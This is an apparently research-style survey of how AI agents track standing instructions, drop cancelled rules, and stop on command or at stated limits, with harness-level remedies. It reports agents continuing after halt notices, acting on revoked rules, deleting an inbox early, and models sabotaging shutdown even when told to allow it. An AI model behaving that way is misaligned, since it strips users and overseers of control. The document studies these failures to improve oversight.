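Wang and colleagues' extractor is designed to preserve rules typed into the chat. A small model, Qwen3.5-9B, reads each user message as it arrives and adds any standing instruction to a list, which the harness places after the summary. The list contained 90.3% of the inserted rules in chats, 93.7% in tool use and 95.1% in research. Compliance rose from about 54% to between 93.4% and 96.3%, close to the result of adding the exact rule by hand.

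The extractor might still have missed Yue's instruction. It keeps only instructions that would clearly still apply if the user asked an unrelated question several turns later, and "Don't action until I tell you to" could look like part of a single request about one inbox. The inbox experiment did not include the extractor, so this is untested. The extractor also reads only the user's messages, so it would miss a company policy the agent had loaded from a file. And it never removes rules from its list, so a rule that the user later cancels would come back after every compaction.

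Summaries of short histories keep more rules, but compacting earlier also means compacting more often, which can cancel the benefit. With gpt-oss-120b and the Pi prompt, a rule at the start of a tool-use history had a 59% chance of surviving compaction at 50,000 tokens and a 36% chance at 100,000. If two compactions at 50,000 tokens replace one at 100,000, and the second is as risky as the first, the rule has a 35% chance (0.59²) of surviving both, about the same as with the single compaction.

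All these remedies put the rule back into the text and rely on the model to follow it. For an action as easy to identify as deletion, the harness can enforce the rule itself. In the inbox experiment, deletion calls ran without separate approval. A harness that blocked them until the user pressed a button would have protected the emails in all 100 sessions, whatever the summary contained.

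## Withdrawal: dropping an instruction the user has cancelled

Compaction can remove a rule that the user still wants. The opposite failure is relapse, in which a model keeps following a rule that the user has cancelled or replaced. A standing instruction can change or end in four ways:

| Change | Example | What holds afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal | "Forget the age limit." | The rule no longer applies |
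| Amendment | "Make that two years, not one." | A new version replaces the old one |
| Temporary exception | "Just this once, sort a newer file too." | The rule pauses for one case, then applies again |
| Expiry | "Until Friday, only touch old files." | The rule ends without another message |

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SpecPath*, write the bookkeeping as

Mₜ = (Mₜ₋₁ \ Dₜ) ∪ Aₜ

The rules in force after a message are the earlier rules, minus any the message cancels, plus any it adds. A withdrawal only cancels a rule, while an amendment cancels the old version and adds a new one. A temporary exception needs a second update to restore the rule. A rule that applies until Friday expires without a new message, so the model has to detect that Friday has passed.

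A withdrawal cancels only the rule it names. In one test case from *TurnFlow* (2026), a user plans an anniversary dinner around several guests' restrictions, two of which later stop applying. The model should drop those two and keep the others. Most tests don't check for this. According to *When Instructions Change* (2026), in almost all earlier multi-turn work the set of constraints only grows, or annotators fix the conflicts in advance.

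### Cancelled rules and outranked rules

A low-priority rule still applies unless it conflicts with a higher-ranked one. If a developer asks for short replies and the user says nothing about length, the replies should be short. A cancelled rule should have no effect, even when no other rule conflicts with it. After "forget the age limit", no remaining instruction tells the agent to move any particular new file, so a model that treated the age limit as merely outranked could find no conflict and keep skipping new files.

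A model has fully dropped a cancelled rule if its responses conform to the rule no more often than they would in a conversation where the user never gave it.

Withdrawing a rule is also different from imposing the opposite rule. "You don't have to use bullet points any more" still allows the model to use them where they suit the content, while "Stop using bullet points" makes any use of them a violation.

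### Relapse or chance?

If a user withdraws the rule "no commas" and the next reply contains none, the model may still be following the rule, or the reply may not have needed a comma. The second explanation is plausible for a five-word reply but unlikely for a full page.

To separate relapse from accidental compliance, *StateWise* measures how often an untrained model satisfies each type of rule by chance, on the same tasks but without the rule. It counts relapse only for types with a chance rate of at most 10%. This excludes bans on a single word, because about 94% of ordinary replies avoid a word such as "very". Every other type had a chance rate below 5%, so "no commas" stayed in. *StateWise* also ignores an amended rule if the new version implies the old one. For example, when a limit falls from 100 words to 80, any reply that meets the new limit also meets the old one.

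The restriction makes the count more trustworthy but misses any relapse on the excluded rules. Some of the relapses it counts may also still be due to chance. With a chance rate of 4%, a model that had dropped the rule completely would appear to relapse 4% of the time.

### Revocation inertia in coding dialogues

A study can avoid the problem by using a rule that no reply satisfies by accident. *Dead text or binding clause?* (Zhu, 2026) does this with 67 short Python tasks. A scripted user sets a task, then asks for two, five or eight extra functions, each empty and with a given name, such as `audit_log`. The user later cancels the second one. The model writes the program, and a checker looks for the cancelled function. If it is there, the model has failed, which Zhu calls "revocation inertia". The table shows how often Qwen3-8B failed this way.

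| Extra functions requested | Cancelled immediately | Cancelled after unrelated requests |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| 5 | 10.5% | 23.8% |
| 8 | 30.4% | 40.3% |

Relapse therefore rises steeply with the number of similar rules, but not with the number of turns after the cancellation, at least up to eight. Two stronger models, Qwen3-Max and Kimi K2.7 Code, never relapsed in about 600 programs each.

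The cancelling message also told the model not to define the function any more, so each relapse broke an explicit ban. Qwen3-8B can't have been imitating its own earlier work, because the scripts contained no replies from the model. In a real conversation, replies that followed the old rule would still be in the text and might make relapse more likely.

Some programs defined the cancelled function next to a comment that it had been removed. In an audit of 182 programs, these comments misled a human annotator four times. Each time, the annotator initially disagreed with the checker after missing a function that was there. Users can tell more reliably whether a cancellation worked by checking the code than by reading the model's description of it.

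Zhu's remedy, ReBIND, keeps a ledger of rules outside the model. When the user cancels a rule, ReBIND keeps its entry but marks it inactive with a "tombstone". Before the model answers, ReBIND replaces the conversation with a fresh prompt that contains the task and a numbered list of the rules in force. Qwen3-8B never reverted to a cancelled rule in 2,968 programs written this way. But deliveries used 1.49 times as many tokens, and in this experiment 6.7–10.6% of replies contained no readable code. Zhu also scripted every conversation, so the experiment didn't test vague cancellations such as "never mind that other thing".

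Simpler remedies achieved part of the gain. In a separate comparison, a one-sentence note about the cancellation cut relapse from 13.5% to 8.7%, and a note stating what to do instead cut it to 4.7%. An irrelevant note of similar length made no detectable difference. When a checker reported violations in the finished program and let the model retry, relapse was 2.5% if the checker accounted for the cancellation and 25.0% if it didn't.

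### Newer models

The stronger models earned their perfect scores on one simple kind of cancellation. Wu and colleagues tested seven models (Grok 4.20, GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GLM-5.2, Kimi K2.7 Code, MiniMax-M3 and Qwen3.7-Max) on five tasks from real software projects. Each agent received a history of requests that ended in the same final requirements. Cancellation didn't lower average success. Agents succeeded in 78.8% of runs when the user stated those requirements directly, 80.3% when the user had cancelled a temporary requirement, and 81.1% when the user had replaced an old one.

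Wu and colleagues give another figure more emphasis. Of 100 sets of runs in which an agent had succeeded on the direct request, 35 included a failure on at least one of four equivalent histories. This is weak evidence of relapse, because repeating the request produced more of the failures (19) than cancellation did (13). Agents also vary from run to run. If every run had an independent 78.7% chance of success, 62% of sets would contain a failure (1 − 0.787⁴). The agents saw the whole history before they wrote any code, so none had to undo work done under a cancelled requirement.

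A proposal that the user rejects should also have no effect on the model's answer, since it was never in force. In an example from *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, a user is pricing four bags, asks about buying two, and then either accepts the change or keeps the original four. In a control version, the user only asks for clarification. The table gives accuracy in percent for four of the models, averaged over maths, code, database and tool-use tasks.

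| Model | No interruption | Clarification | Change accepted | Change rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 48.8 | 45.8 | 44.1 | 30.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 63.5 | 61.4 | 60.1 | 54.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 61.5 | 54.2 | 62.5 | 58.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 56.3 | 55.8 | 50.7 | 54.1 |

Qwen3-8B did much worse after a rejected proposal, and GPT-5.6 Luna did noticeably worse. Claude Sonnet 5 did worse after a harmless clarification than after a rejected change, so any interruption may affect that model more than the cancelled content does. Across ten models, the rejected detail appeared in 59.6% of the new errors that followed a rejection. Newer models can evidently still act on something the user has ruled out, though how often varies by model.

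Simple amendments cause less trouble. In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026), users changed two details of a request. GPT-5.5's accuracy fell by two to four percentage points on maths, database and search tasks and rose by four on coding. When users switched to a related task instead, its accuracy on the database tasks fell by 15 points.

### StateWise: tracking rules and obeying them

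*StateWise* tries to train relapse out of the model, so that it needs no external ledger. The researchers generate conversations of four to eight turns from five kinds of edit:

| Edit | Example | Effect on the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Add | "Keep it under 100 words." | A rule becomes active |
| Amend | "Make that 80." | The new version becomes active and the old one is cancelled |
| Revoke | "Drop the word limit." | The rule is cancelled |
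| Distract | An unrelated question | None |
| Return | "Back to the summary." | None; active rules still hold |

Because software generates each conversation from a list of edits, the researchers know which rules are active and which are cancelled at every turn. Persistence is the share of active rules that a reply satisfies. Relapse is the share of cancelled rules that it satisfies, excluding rules that replies often satisfy by chance. A conversation succeeds only if every reply satisfies all the active rules and none of the cancelled rules counted toward relapse. The test needs both measures because a model that dropped every rule whenever the user cancelled one would never relapse.

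Before training, persistence in Llama-3.1-8B fell from 0.887 at the first turn to 0.653 at the eighth. Relapse stayed between 0.09 and 0.13 throughout, which agrees with Zhu's finding that a cancelled rule doesn't lose its influence as the conversation goes on. Asking the model to list the active and cancelled rules before each reply lowered average persistence from 0.793 to 0.587 and raised relapse from 0.109 to 0.162. Only 0.3% of the lists were correct, so they probably misled the model.

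The training has three stages:

1. **Supervised fine-tuning.** The model learns from 9,238 examples to follow checkable rules in single prompts, to list the active and cancelled rules in a conversation, and to reply when given the correct list.
2. **Self-training.** The model writes a list and a reply for each turn of new conversations. The researchers keep a turn only if the list is exactly right, the reply satisfies every active rule, and it satisfies no counted cancelled rule. They then train the model on the turns they kept.
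3. **Preference learning.** The model learns from 931 pairs of its own replies. In about 70% of pairs, the rejected reply follows a cancelled rule and the preferred reply doesn't. In the rest, the rejected reply breaks an active rule.

The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B. The familiar set uses the 12 rule types from training, and the held-out set adds six new types.

| Version | Relapse, familiar | Relapse, held-out | Persistence, held-out |
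|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.110 | 0.130 | 0.799 |
| Trained on single prompts only | 0.148 | 0.164 | 0.847 |
| After stage 2 | 0.258 | 0.246 | 0.853 |
| After stage 3 | 0.042 | 0.094 | 0.834 |
| Untrained, with a correct list of active rules | 0.084 | 0.148 | 0.877 |
| Same, plus cancelled rules marked "do not follow" | 0.333 | 0.380 | 0.871 |

After stage 2, the model listed the rules correctly on 92% of familiar turns but relapsed about twice as often as before training. Stage 3 cut relapse sharply, though list accuracy fell to 89%. Tracking rules and obeying them are therefore separate skills, and training can improve either without the other. *Constraint Adherence in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* found a similar gap for active rules, with models restating a brief correctly while breaking it. The trained model's tracking generalised poorly, and only 51% of its lists were correct on the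 held-out set.

Relapse probably rose because the early stages reward the model for following the rules in the conversation, and a cancelled rule is still there, worded like any other. Stage 2 removes relapsed replies from the training data, so the model doesn't see one marked as wrong until Stage 3. Using only pairs about active rules raised held-out relapse further, to 0.284. With half the labels swapped, it stayed at 0.242.

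The doubling may be somewhat overstated, because *StateWise* measured chance rates only on the untrained model. Much of the relapse after stage 2 involved rules such as "no commas" and "no digits". If training made the model use fewer commas in general, some replies without commas would count as relapses even though the cancelled rule hadn't influenced them.

The last two rows of the table help explain why ReBIND worked so well. Giving Llama a correct list of active rules hardly changed held-out relapse, whereas ReBIND's list eliminated relapse in Qwen3-8B. *StateWise* added its list to the conversation, but ReBIND replaced the conversation, so the model never read the cancelled rule. Marking cancelled rules "do not follow" nearly tripled relapse, which seems to conflict with the benefit of Zhu's one-sentence note, although the models, rules and wording all differed. Both studies found less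 relapse when the list left cancelled rules out.

Correctly restating the user's current request doesn't always fully restore a stronger model's performance. When Tack and colleagues did this at every turn, GPT-5.5's accuracy on database tasks after a task switch rose from 65% to 75%, still below the 80% it reached with a single prompt.

The training in *StateWise* also lowered scores on two instruction-following benchmarks. On IFEval, a test of single prompts, the share of prompts on which the model followed every instruction fell from 72.5% to 66.0%. On the third turn of Multi-IF, where rules accumulate and never lapse, the score fell from 40.0% to 33.6%. Averaging the weights of the trained and untrained models brought these scores back to 70.6% and 40.7%, but held-out relapse returned to 0.152. The averaged model had the highest rate of fully successful conversations, 41.3%, compared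 with 29.0% for the untrained model and 37.0% after stage 3.

Relapse fell more in Qwen2.5-7B, from 0.230 to 0.144. It fell less in a second training run on Llama, from 0.124 to 0.097, and that drop could have been chance. All of this evidence comes from models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, scripted users and rules about formatting. The edits don't include temporary exceptions or expiry, so the results don't show whether the training would help a model resume a paused rule.

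### Withdrawn permission

A user can withdraw an approval as well as a restriction. For example, the user might write "go ahead and delete the duplicates" and later "actually, don't delete anything else". If the agent then reverts to the old permission, it deletes files, whereas reverting to the old age limit only leaves some files unsorted.

The relapse studies don't test permissions, so we can only infer that a model that keeps following old rules would also keep acting on an old approval. The closest evidence suggests that the strongest models do this much less than weaker ones. In *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 almost always held back after a notice that an approval or its conditions had changed, while Gemma 4 31B and Qwen2.5-7B did so less often. Without a notice, all five mostly went ahead.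 The notices arrived mid-task, so the result doesn't establish how well a model would remember a withdrawal from 20 turns earlier.

An agent can't follow a withdrawal that never reaches its context, for example when the user revokes access on a settings page. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found that existing work includes ways to grant and check permissions but almost none to revoke them while an agent is running or let them expire. A harness can enforce the withdrawal by checking for a current approval immediately before each deletion, regardless of the permissions in the model's context.

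## Stopping: ending on command or at a stated limit

A user who withdraws permission to delete files rules out one kind of action. A user who tells the agent to stop rules out all of them, including the lookups that "do nothing until you have answered" would allow. From the moment the user says stop, the trace must satisfy

¬act W resume

where "act" means starting any tool call and "resume" is a message from the user restarting the work. An approval constraint has the same form, but a stop takes effect partway through a job, when the agent may have further steps planned and a command already running.

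A direct command is only one of four kinds of stopping condition.

| Stopping condition | Example | What the model must notice | Who can verify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task is done | "Stop when the tests pass" | That the result meets the request | A checker if the user named a test, otherwise a judge or the user |
| A stated limit is reached | "Stop after three attempts" | How many attempts it has made | Software that counts them |
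| A stated kind of evidence appears | "Stop if the searches turn up nothing useful" | What each result means for the task | A judge for each result, software for the count |
| The user says stop | "Stop" | A new message from the user | Software that compares the time of the message with later tool calls |

Completion is hard to verify when the user gives no test for it, and agents can stop too late or too early. An agent may keep tidying a folder long after the user would be satisfied, or it may guess a missing value and report the task as complete, as Claude Fable 5 sometimes did.

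Someone has to define an attempt before software can count attempts toward a limit. When a model provider was overloaded, Joshi's harness sent 18 requests in six bursts of three, but the screen never showed more than "try 2 of 10", and the log recorded three attempts. Similarly, if an agent told to stop after three attempts at a bug edits the code twice before running the test, that could count as one attempt or two.

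### Three useless searches

Suppose a user asks an agent to search old emails for the date of the last boiler service and adds, "stop after three useless searches".

| Search | What it returns | Useless in a row | Useless in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An advert for new boilers | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | An email naming the company that services the boiler | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | That company's newsletter | 1 | 2 |
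| 4 | An invoice for a different address | 2 | 3 |
| 5 | Nothing | 3 | 4 |

The agent should stop after search 4 if the user meant three failed searches in total, and after search 5 if the user meant three in a row. Counting failures in a row makes more sense here, because search 2 gave the agent a company name to search for, so the failure before it is weak evidence of whether the next search will work.

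Under either reading, the model has to judge each result, keep count, and act when the count reaches three. A program can check the last two steps only after someone has labelled the results. If a judge labels the newsletter useful because it contained the company's phone number, both counts change.

### Judging results useless and searching on

Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, measured agents' judgments separately from their actions. The agents answered questions that required two facts, using a collection of ten paragraphs. An agent could search, look up a keyword or answer, with at most eight actions per question.

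To simulate a broken search tool, the researchers replaced its results with paragraphs from unrelated questions. In some runs every result was wrong. In others the tool recovered after one to three failures, so an agent that always gave up early would lose answers it could have found. After each result, they asked a copy of the agent whether it was useful, and kept this check out of the original conversation.

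The tests covered three small models, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, along with Qwen3-32B, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Search-R1, a model trained to search. Wherever judgments were recorded, the agents called the broken tool's results useless 97–100% of the time. Four of the models could also recognise a good result, calling a relevant paragraph useful 77–98% of the time when they first retrieved it, though Qwen2.5-7B did so only 57% of the time.

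These judgments rarely made the agents stop. After judging five results in a row useless, Qwen3-8B gave an answer on 1 of 292 questions, Llama-3.1-8B on 1 of 282, Qwen2.5-7B on 3 of 122 and Qwen3-32B on 19 of 284. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 1 of 284, although it got 114 of the 284 right when software forced it to answer at that point. Claude Sonnet 5 was better at stopping, but it still ran out of actions on 45% of the questions where, in a parallel run, it had judged five results in a row useless.

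Continuing to search was wasteful, but it isn't yet evidence that agents disobey stopping conditions, because the basic prompt didn't contain one. It included neither a limit on actions nor permission to answer without evidence.

### Permission, a budget and a stated rule

Zhang and colleagues then added instructions to the prompt. To see what triggered a stop, they compared agents that had taken the same number of steps but had seen different results:

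Δ = P(answers | every result so far judged useless) − P(answers | latest result judged useless, an earlier one useful)

Δ is positive if an agent stops because useless results have accumulated, and zero if it stops at a fixed step or at the deadline. It is negative if the agent answers more readily once it has found something useful, which can be sensible. In a simulation, an agent that always stopped after five useless results in a row scored +0.38, so a perfectly obedient agent should score roughly that.

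| Model | Basic prompt | Permission to answer from memory | Stated budget | Stated rule | Rule enforced by software |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.11 | −0.16 | −0.18 | −0.31 | +0.33 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.02 | −0.19 | −0.10 | +0.09 | +0.37 |
| Qwen3-8B | −0.06 | −0.32 | −0.20 | −0.18 | +0.33 |
| Qwen3-32B | −0.07 | +0.01 | 0.00 | +0.08 | +0.33 |

Allowing Qwen3-8B to answer from memory made it stop early regardless of the evidence. When the tool would have recovered after three failures, the model answered before seeing any real result on 55% of questions. Its success rate rose from 0.7% to 20.0% when the tool never recovered, but fell from 50.0% to 36.7% when the tool recovered after three failures. The overall success rates of the other two small models hardly changed.

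The budget prompt included the eight-action limit, a warning that an unanswered question counted as wrong, and the number of actions remaining. On questions with a broken tool, the small models given this prompt submitted 51–79% of their answers on the last action. Doubling the budget moved the typical answer from the eighth action to the sixteenth and about doubled the number of searches, but did not improve success.

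This is partly successful as a response to a limit, because a user who allows eight actions has no reason to object if the agent uses all eight. With the broken tool, Llama-3.1-8B answered 215 of 300 questions in time, up from 4 under the basic prompt. But even when shown a countdown, the small models failed to answer 22–42% of these questions, compared with less than 1% for Qwen3-32B.

Under the stated rule, which is the closest to a real user's instruction, the agent was supposed to stop consulting the collection after five consecutive useless results and answer from its own knowledge. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-32B partly followed the rule, each with a Δ about a quarter of its value under enforcement. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B often answered early, regardless of how they had judged the results.

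The permission, rather than the rule, may cause some of that early answering, because the researchers added the rule to a prompt that already contained the permission. Compared with the permission alone, adding the rule moved Qwen3-8B (from −0.32 to −0.18) and Llama-3.1-8B (from −0.19 to +0.09) in the right direction, and only Qwen2.5-7B got worse.

Claude Haiku 4.5 also partly followed the rule. When the tool never recovered, the model answered 56.5% of questions, typically on its seventh action. It should have answered on the sixth, after five useless results.

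Losing count doesn't explain the failures. In another condition, the researchers wrote each judgment and the running count into the conversation, then asked the agent to weigh continuing against answering. The small models still didn't stop on the count, with Δ between −0.14 and −0.24.

### The same rule in software

In the enforced version, the harness counted how many results in a row the model judged useless. After five, it allowed the model only to answer. The positive Δ follows from this design, so success is the more informative measure. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the working tool and five patterns of failure.

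| Model | Basic prompt | Stated budget | Stated rule | Enforced rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.2 | 32.8 | 20.6 | 23.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26.3 | 31.2 | 26.7 | 32.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 44.8 | 46.4 | 43.9 | 47.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 50.9 | 58.1 | 52.6 | 57.2 |

Every model did better when the rule was enforced than when the same rule was stated in words. The stated budget worked about as well as enforcement, or better for Qwen2.5-7B, but it made the small models' stopping point depend on the deadline. When the tool never recovered, these models also made more tool calls with the stated budget than with enforcement. Measuring only correct answers would not reveal these differences.

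Software that strictly enforces a stopping rule will also end searches that should continue. When the tool recovered after five failures, just as the rule cut off the search, enforcement lowered success by 21 percentage points for Qwen3-8B and 14 for Qwen3-32B. Users accept this risk when they say "stop after three useless searches", but a developer who builds in a fixed threshold makes that decision for them.

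### A halt message in a tool result

A command to stop should be simpler to follow, because the model doesn't have to evaluate any evidence. Munirathinam (2026), in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, sent a halt notice to six models during a simulated task and counted a trial as a success only if the agent made no further tool calls. The agents stopped in 28 of 120 trials. Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in all 20 of its trials. GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Llama-3.3-70B each stopped in zero to five of their 20 trials.

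The notice was a line in a tool result, not a message from a user. It had a machine-readable header and text telling any automated agent to stop and return control to its operator. There is good reason not to trust such text, which has no authority of its own in OpenAI's ranking and could be a prompt injection. On that view, the five models were right to continue, and Gemini's perfect score might mean that any web page could stop it.

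Two of Munirathinam's other experiments help test this objection. In one, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini ran a four-part health check on a server. After the first or second command, the same halt text appeared either in the command's output or as a message in the conversation.

| Where the halt text appeared | Agent mentioned it | Agent stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Command output | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Conversation message | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

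Moving the halt message out of the tool result made both models notice it, but neither stopped. They ran about 2.5 more commands in both cases, which was most of the remaining work. When they had noticed the message, they mentioned it afterwards.

In the other experiment, the tool result that an agent received on first connecting to a server included a notice that the system prohibited automated access. GPT-4o-mini withdrew in all 20 trials and GPT-4o in 15. These models obeyed a tool result before they had started the task, so distrust of tool text can't fully explain why they ignored the halt. They may have overlooked the halt line, which was attached to the disk and memory figures they were looking for.

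The objection is still open for the other models that carried on, because Munirathinam didn't give them the halt as a conversation message. Even for the two OpenAI models, the evidence about a user's own command is indirect, because the paper doesn't state which role the conversation message had, and the message was still worded as an automated notice. Both models are also old, and with only two or three harmless commands left, finishing may have seemed more helpful than stopping.

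### What a fair test needs

A fair test would put the stop command in the user role, phrase it the way people do, and deliver it before the model chooses its next tool call. The log should record when the message entered the model's context. Otherwise, evaluators may blame the model for an action it chose before the message arrived.

The agent also needs enough work left for stopping to matter, including some actions that would be harmful to continue. One control would leave out the command, to show that the agent wouldn't have finished at that point anyway. Another would replace it with a neutral message such as "thanks", because a model that ends its turn after any interruption would appear obedient. A third would place a false "stop" in a tool result. The test needs to report how often the model obeys the user's command and how often it ignores the planted one, since it should do both.

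A test of stopping should also check that the agent stays stopped. *DuplexAct* (2026), a benchmark for spoken assistants, separately scores whether the assistant stops speaking when a user interrupts and whether it stays silent while the user is still talking. An equivalent test for an agent would check that it makes no new tool calls until the user restarts the work. The test should then send "continue" and check that the agent resumes the task and still follows its other constraints.

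Existing studies test related situations, but not this one. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) interrupted six models during web tasks to add, revise or retract part of the request, and found that even capable agents often carried on with outdated assumptions. But these users wanted a different result, so the agent still had work to do. Munirathinam also cites experiments by Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2025) in which models learned that their environment would shut down before they could finish. Some sabotaged the shutdown, in up to 97% of runs for one setting, even when explicitly told to allow it. Sabotage is a more serious failure than finishing a health check, but these experiments tested a shutdown mechanism rather than a user's request to pause.

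### When the model cooperates and the work continues

Even a model that obeys perfectly can stop only its own requests, so the software around it has to stop everything else. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) examined that software in six open-source frameworks for building agents: LangGraph, its JavaScript version LangGraph.js, LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework, OpenAI Agents SDK and CrewAI. The main tests used fixed programs instead of a model, so every failure in them came from the software.

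Many frameworks can run several actions in parallel. Suppose one step contains both a request for the user to approve a clean-up plan and a command that deletes duplicates. The framework pauses the branch waiting for approval but runs the other, so the duplicates are already deleted when the user clicks "reject".

| What a user would expect | What happened in the tests |
|---|---|
| Nothing that needs approval runs during the pause | An action alongside the request ran in all five frameworks that ask before acting |
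| A rejected action never happens | It had already happened in the same five |
| Resuming doesn't repeat an action | LangGraph and LangGraph.js repeated an action completed before the pause; three others didn't |
| Nothing takes effect after cancellation | Some kinds of tool finished their work afterwards in all six |
| Nothing takes effect after a reported timeout | Actions did so in three of the six |

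CrewAI is missing from the first two rows because it asks for feedback only after a tool has run.

Whether an action runs during an approval pause depends on its position relative to the approval request. In 1,000 randomly generated LangGraph workflows, all 577 actions scheduled alongside the request ran during the pause, while none of the 363 placed after it did. A pause on one branch therefore doesn't cover the whole run, but a developer can prevent this failure by making the action depend on the approval.

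With live models, Khan recorded an action during the pause in 215 of 1,200 LangGraph runs. Each model had 300 runs, and the action occurred in 133 with GPT-4o, 56 with Llama-3.3-70B, 26 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and none with a DeepSeek model. The experiment's software always placed the sensitive action on a separate branch from the approval request, so the differences between models reflect how often each one requested that action together with others. Khan also chose three tasks that encouraged such combined requests.

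On ordinary customer-service tasks, the two models tested mostly made changes one at a time, which offers some protection. But this behavior depends on the task. When a job contained two independent changes, such as deploying software and notifying the team, GPT-4o requested both together in all 500 runs.

Cancellation, by contrast, fails because a framework can stop waiting for a tool without stopping the tool itself. In three of the Python frameworks, one type of tool ended cleanly when Khan cancelled the run, but the same work in a separate thread continued and took effect. A user who cancelled a run would have no way to tell which had happened.

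Joshi gives an example of this in a working product, where an interrupted 30-second command finished even though the harness had reported it as aborted. The agent's loop stopped as it should, and the harness sent no further request to the model. But the process waited for the command to end and then exited with a success code. In a single run with a three-second timeout, the harness reported a timeout, but the command still finished and held up the turn for 45 seconds.

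The false report can cause a second mistake. When the user resumes, a model that reads "aborted before completion" may reasonably run the command again, which would send a payment or an email twice. A truthful result would mark the outcome as unknown and include an instruction to check before repeating the action.

Khan's remedy, SoundGate, is a separate program that every action must pass through before it takes effect. It holds actions during a pause, discards rejected ones, and blocks repeats and anything that arrives after cancellation. With SoundGate in place, none of the same 1,200 live runs produced an action during the pause. It covers only tools that the developer has connected to it, and it can't recall an email that has already been sent.

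### Dividing the job

The software should deliver the user's stop command, refuse new tool calls, end running processes where it can and report what happened. None of this requires judgment, and a model can't do it reliably by writing text. Munirathinam's harness scanned each tool result for the halt notice and ended the loop itself, which stopped the agent in 120 of 120 trials. The design guarantees this result, but it shows that a Stop button can work without relying on the model to comply. Software should also enforce limits on steps, time and spending for the same reason.

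The model has to judge whether the task is done, whether a search result is useful, and what the user meant, because software can't make those judgments. A simple program can sometimes substitute for them. Zhang and colleagues tested one that marked a result as useless if it shared few words with the question. It did about as well as the small models' judgments when the paragraphs were unrelated to the question, but when the broken tool returned paragraphs on the right topic, enforcement based on the models' judgments produced more correct answers for all three models.

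The model and the harness can share a single stopping rule. In another version, the harness searched the model's ordinary reasoning for statements that a result was useless and forced an answer after five such statements. This version didn't need to ask the model an extra question after each result, and for Llama-3.1-8B and both Qwen3 models, its success rate was within one percentage point of the rate under the original enforced rule. It hardly worked for Qwen2.5-7B, which seldom wrote down whether a result was useful.

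A typed "stop" also needs both the harness and the model. A harness that matches fixed phrases can miss a clear command, as probably happened with some of Summer Yue's messages to the agent deleting her inbox. It could also halt a whole job when the user wrote "stop sorting the photos and do the invoices". It would be safer for the harness to hold every new tool call as soon as any user message arrives, until the model has read it and decided whether the user wants to stop everything, drop one part or just add a detail.

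## Training models to keep track of instructions, wait and stop

Software can pause a tool call or end a run, but the model must still work out which of the user's rules apply, and it learns to do this in training. What it learns depends on what the training score measures. If the score doesn't measure when the agent acts, or whether it stops following rules the user has cancelled, training doesn't reward the model for improving at either.

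### What the reward has to include

Suppose a user has told an agent not to delete anything until told to, and to keep messages under 50 words. The user has also cancelled an earlier rule to begin every message with the date. The agent finds some duplicate files, and the table shows scores for three attempts at the next step. The first two scores are the share of active rules the attempt satisfies. The third is that share minus 0.2 for following the cancelled rule.

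| Attempt | Last reply only | Whole trace | Whole trace, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists the duplicates, asks whether to delete them, ends its turn | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Deletes the duplicates, then sends the same message | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Same as the first attempt, but begins the message with the date | 1 | 1 | 0.8 |

GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning, has the model make several attempts at a task and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. When the score covers only the last reply, all three attempts score the same, so the model learns nothing from them. With the full score, the average is 0.77, and training favours the first attempt (+0.23) over the one that deleted early (−0.27). The third attempt is still slightly above average (+0.03) because the early deletion lowered the average. A penalty for following cancelled rules therefore works best when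 the other attempts don't contain worse mistakes.

Such early actions do occur, as with the cancelled flights Liu and colleagues reported. An agent that then truthfully tells the user the rebooking failed could still get a perfect score if only that message is scored.

Checking only the final state of the files or accounts can also miss a skipped step. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Amazon researchers trained an open model in eight stages. In the stage for general tool use, the agent earns a reward of 1 if the simulated app ends in the right state and 0 otherwise. One task asks for a playlist of an artist's most popular tracks. If the user had added "show me the list first", an agent that skipped this step would produce the same playlist and earn the same reward.

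Developers also have to decide how to combine several constraints into one reward. *Replay Failures as Successes* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) describes the trade-off between an all-or-nothing reward and an average. An all-or-nothing reward is often zero for every attempt. If a model has an independent 70% chance of satisfying each of eight constraints, it satisfies all eight in 5.8% of attempts, and 39% of groups of 16 attempts contain no success to learn from. An average avoids this but doesn't show which constraint failed. In the example above, an agent that deletes early and one that waits but writes 80 words would both score 0.5.

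One remedy is to take some failed replies, remove the unmet constraints from each instruction, and reward the same reply as a success on the shorter instruction. The reply still counts as a failure on the full instruction, so the model can learn what difference the removed constraints make. This suits replies that miss a word limit. But if an agent deleted files too early, the method would reward the deletion whenever the ban on early deletion is absent. That is technically correct, but it could strengthen the habit that the ban is meant to restrain.

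### Chained tasks in one prompt

Early training for multi-step instructions addressed a simpler failure, in which a model given several tasks at once did only some of them. In *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models with Sequential Instructions*, Hu, Yu and colleagues (2025) asked models to repeat a question and then answer it. After ordinary fine-tuning on the public Alpaca dataset, Llama-3-8B did both in only 27 of 100 cases.

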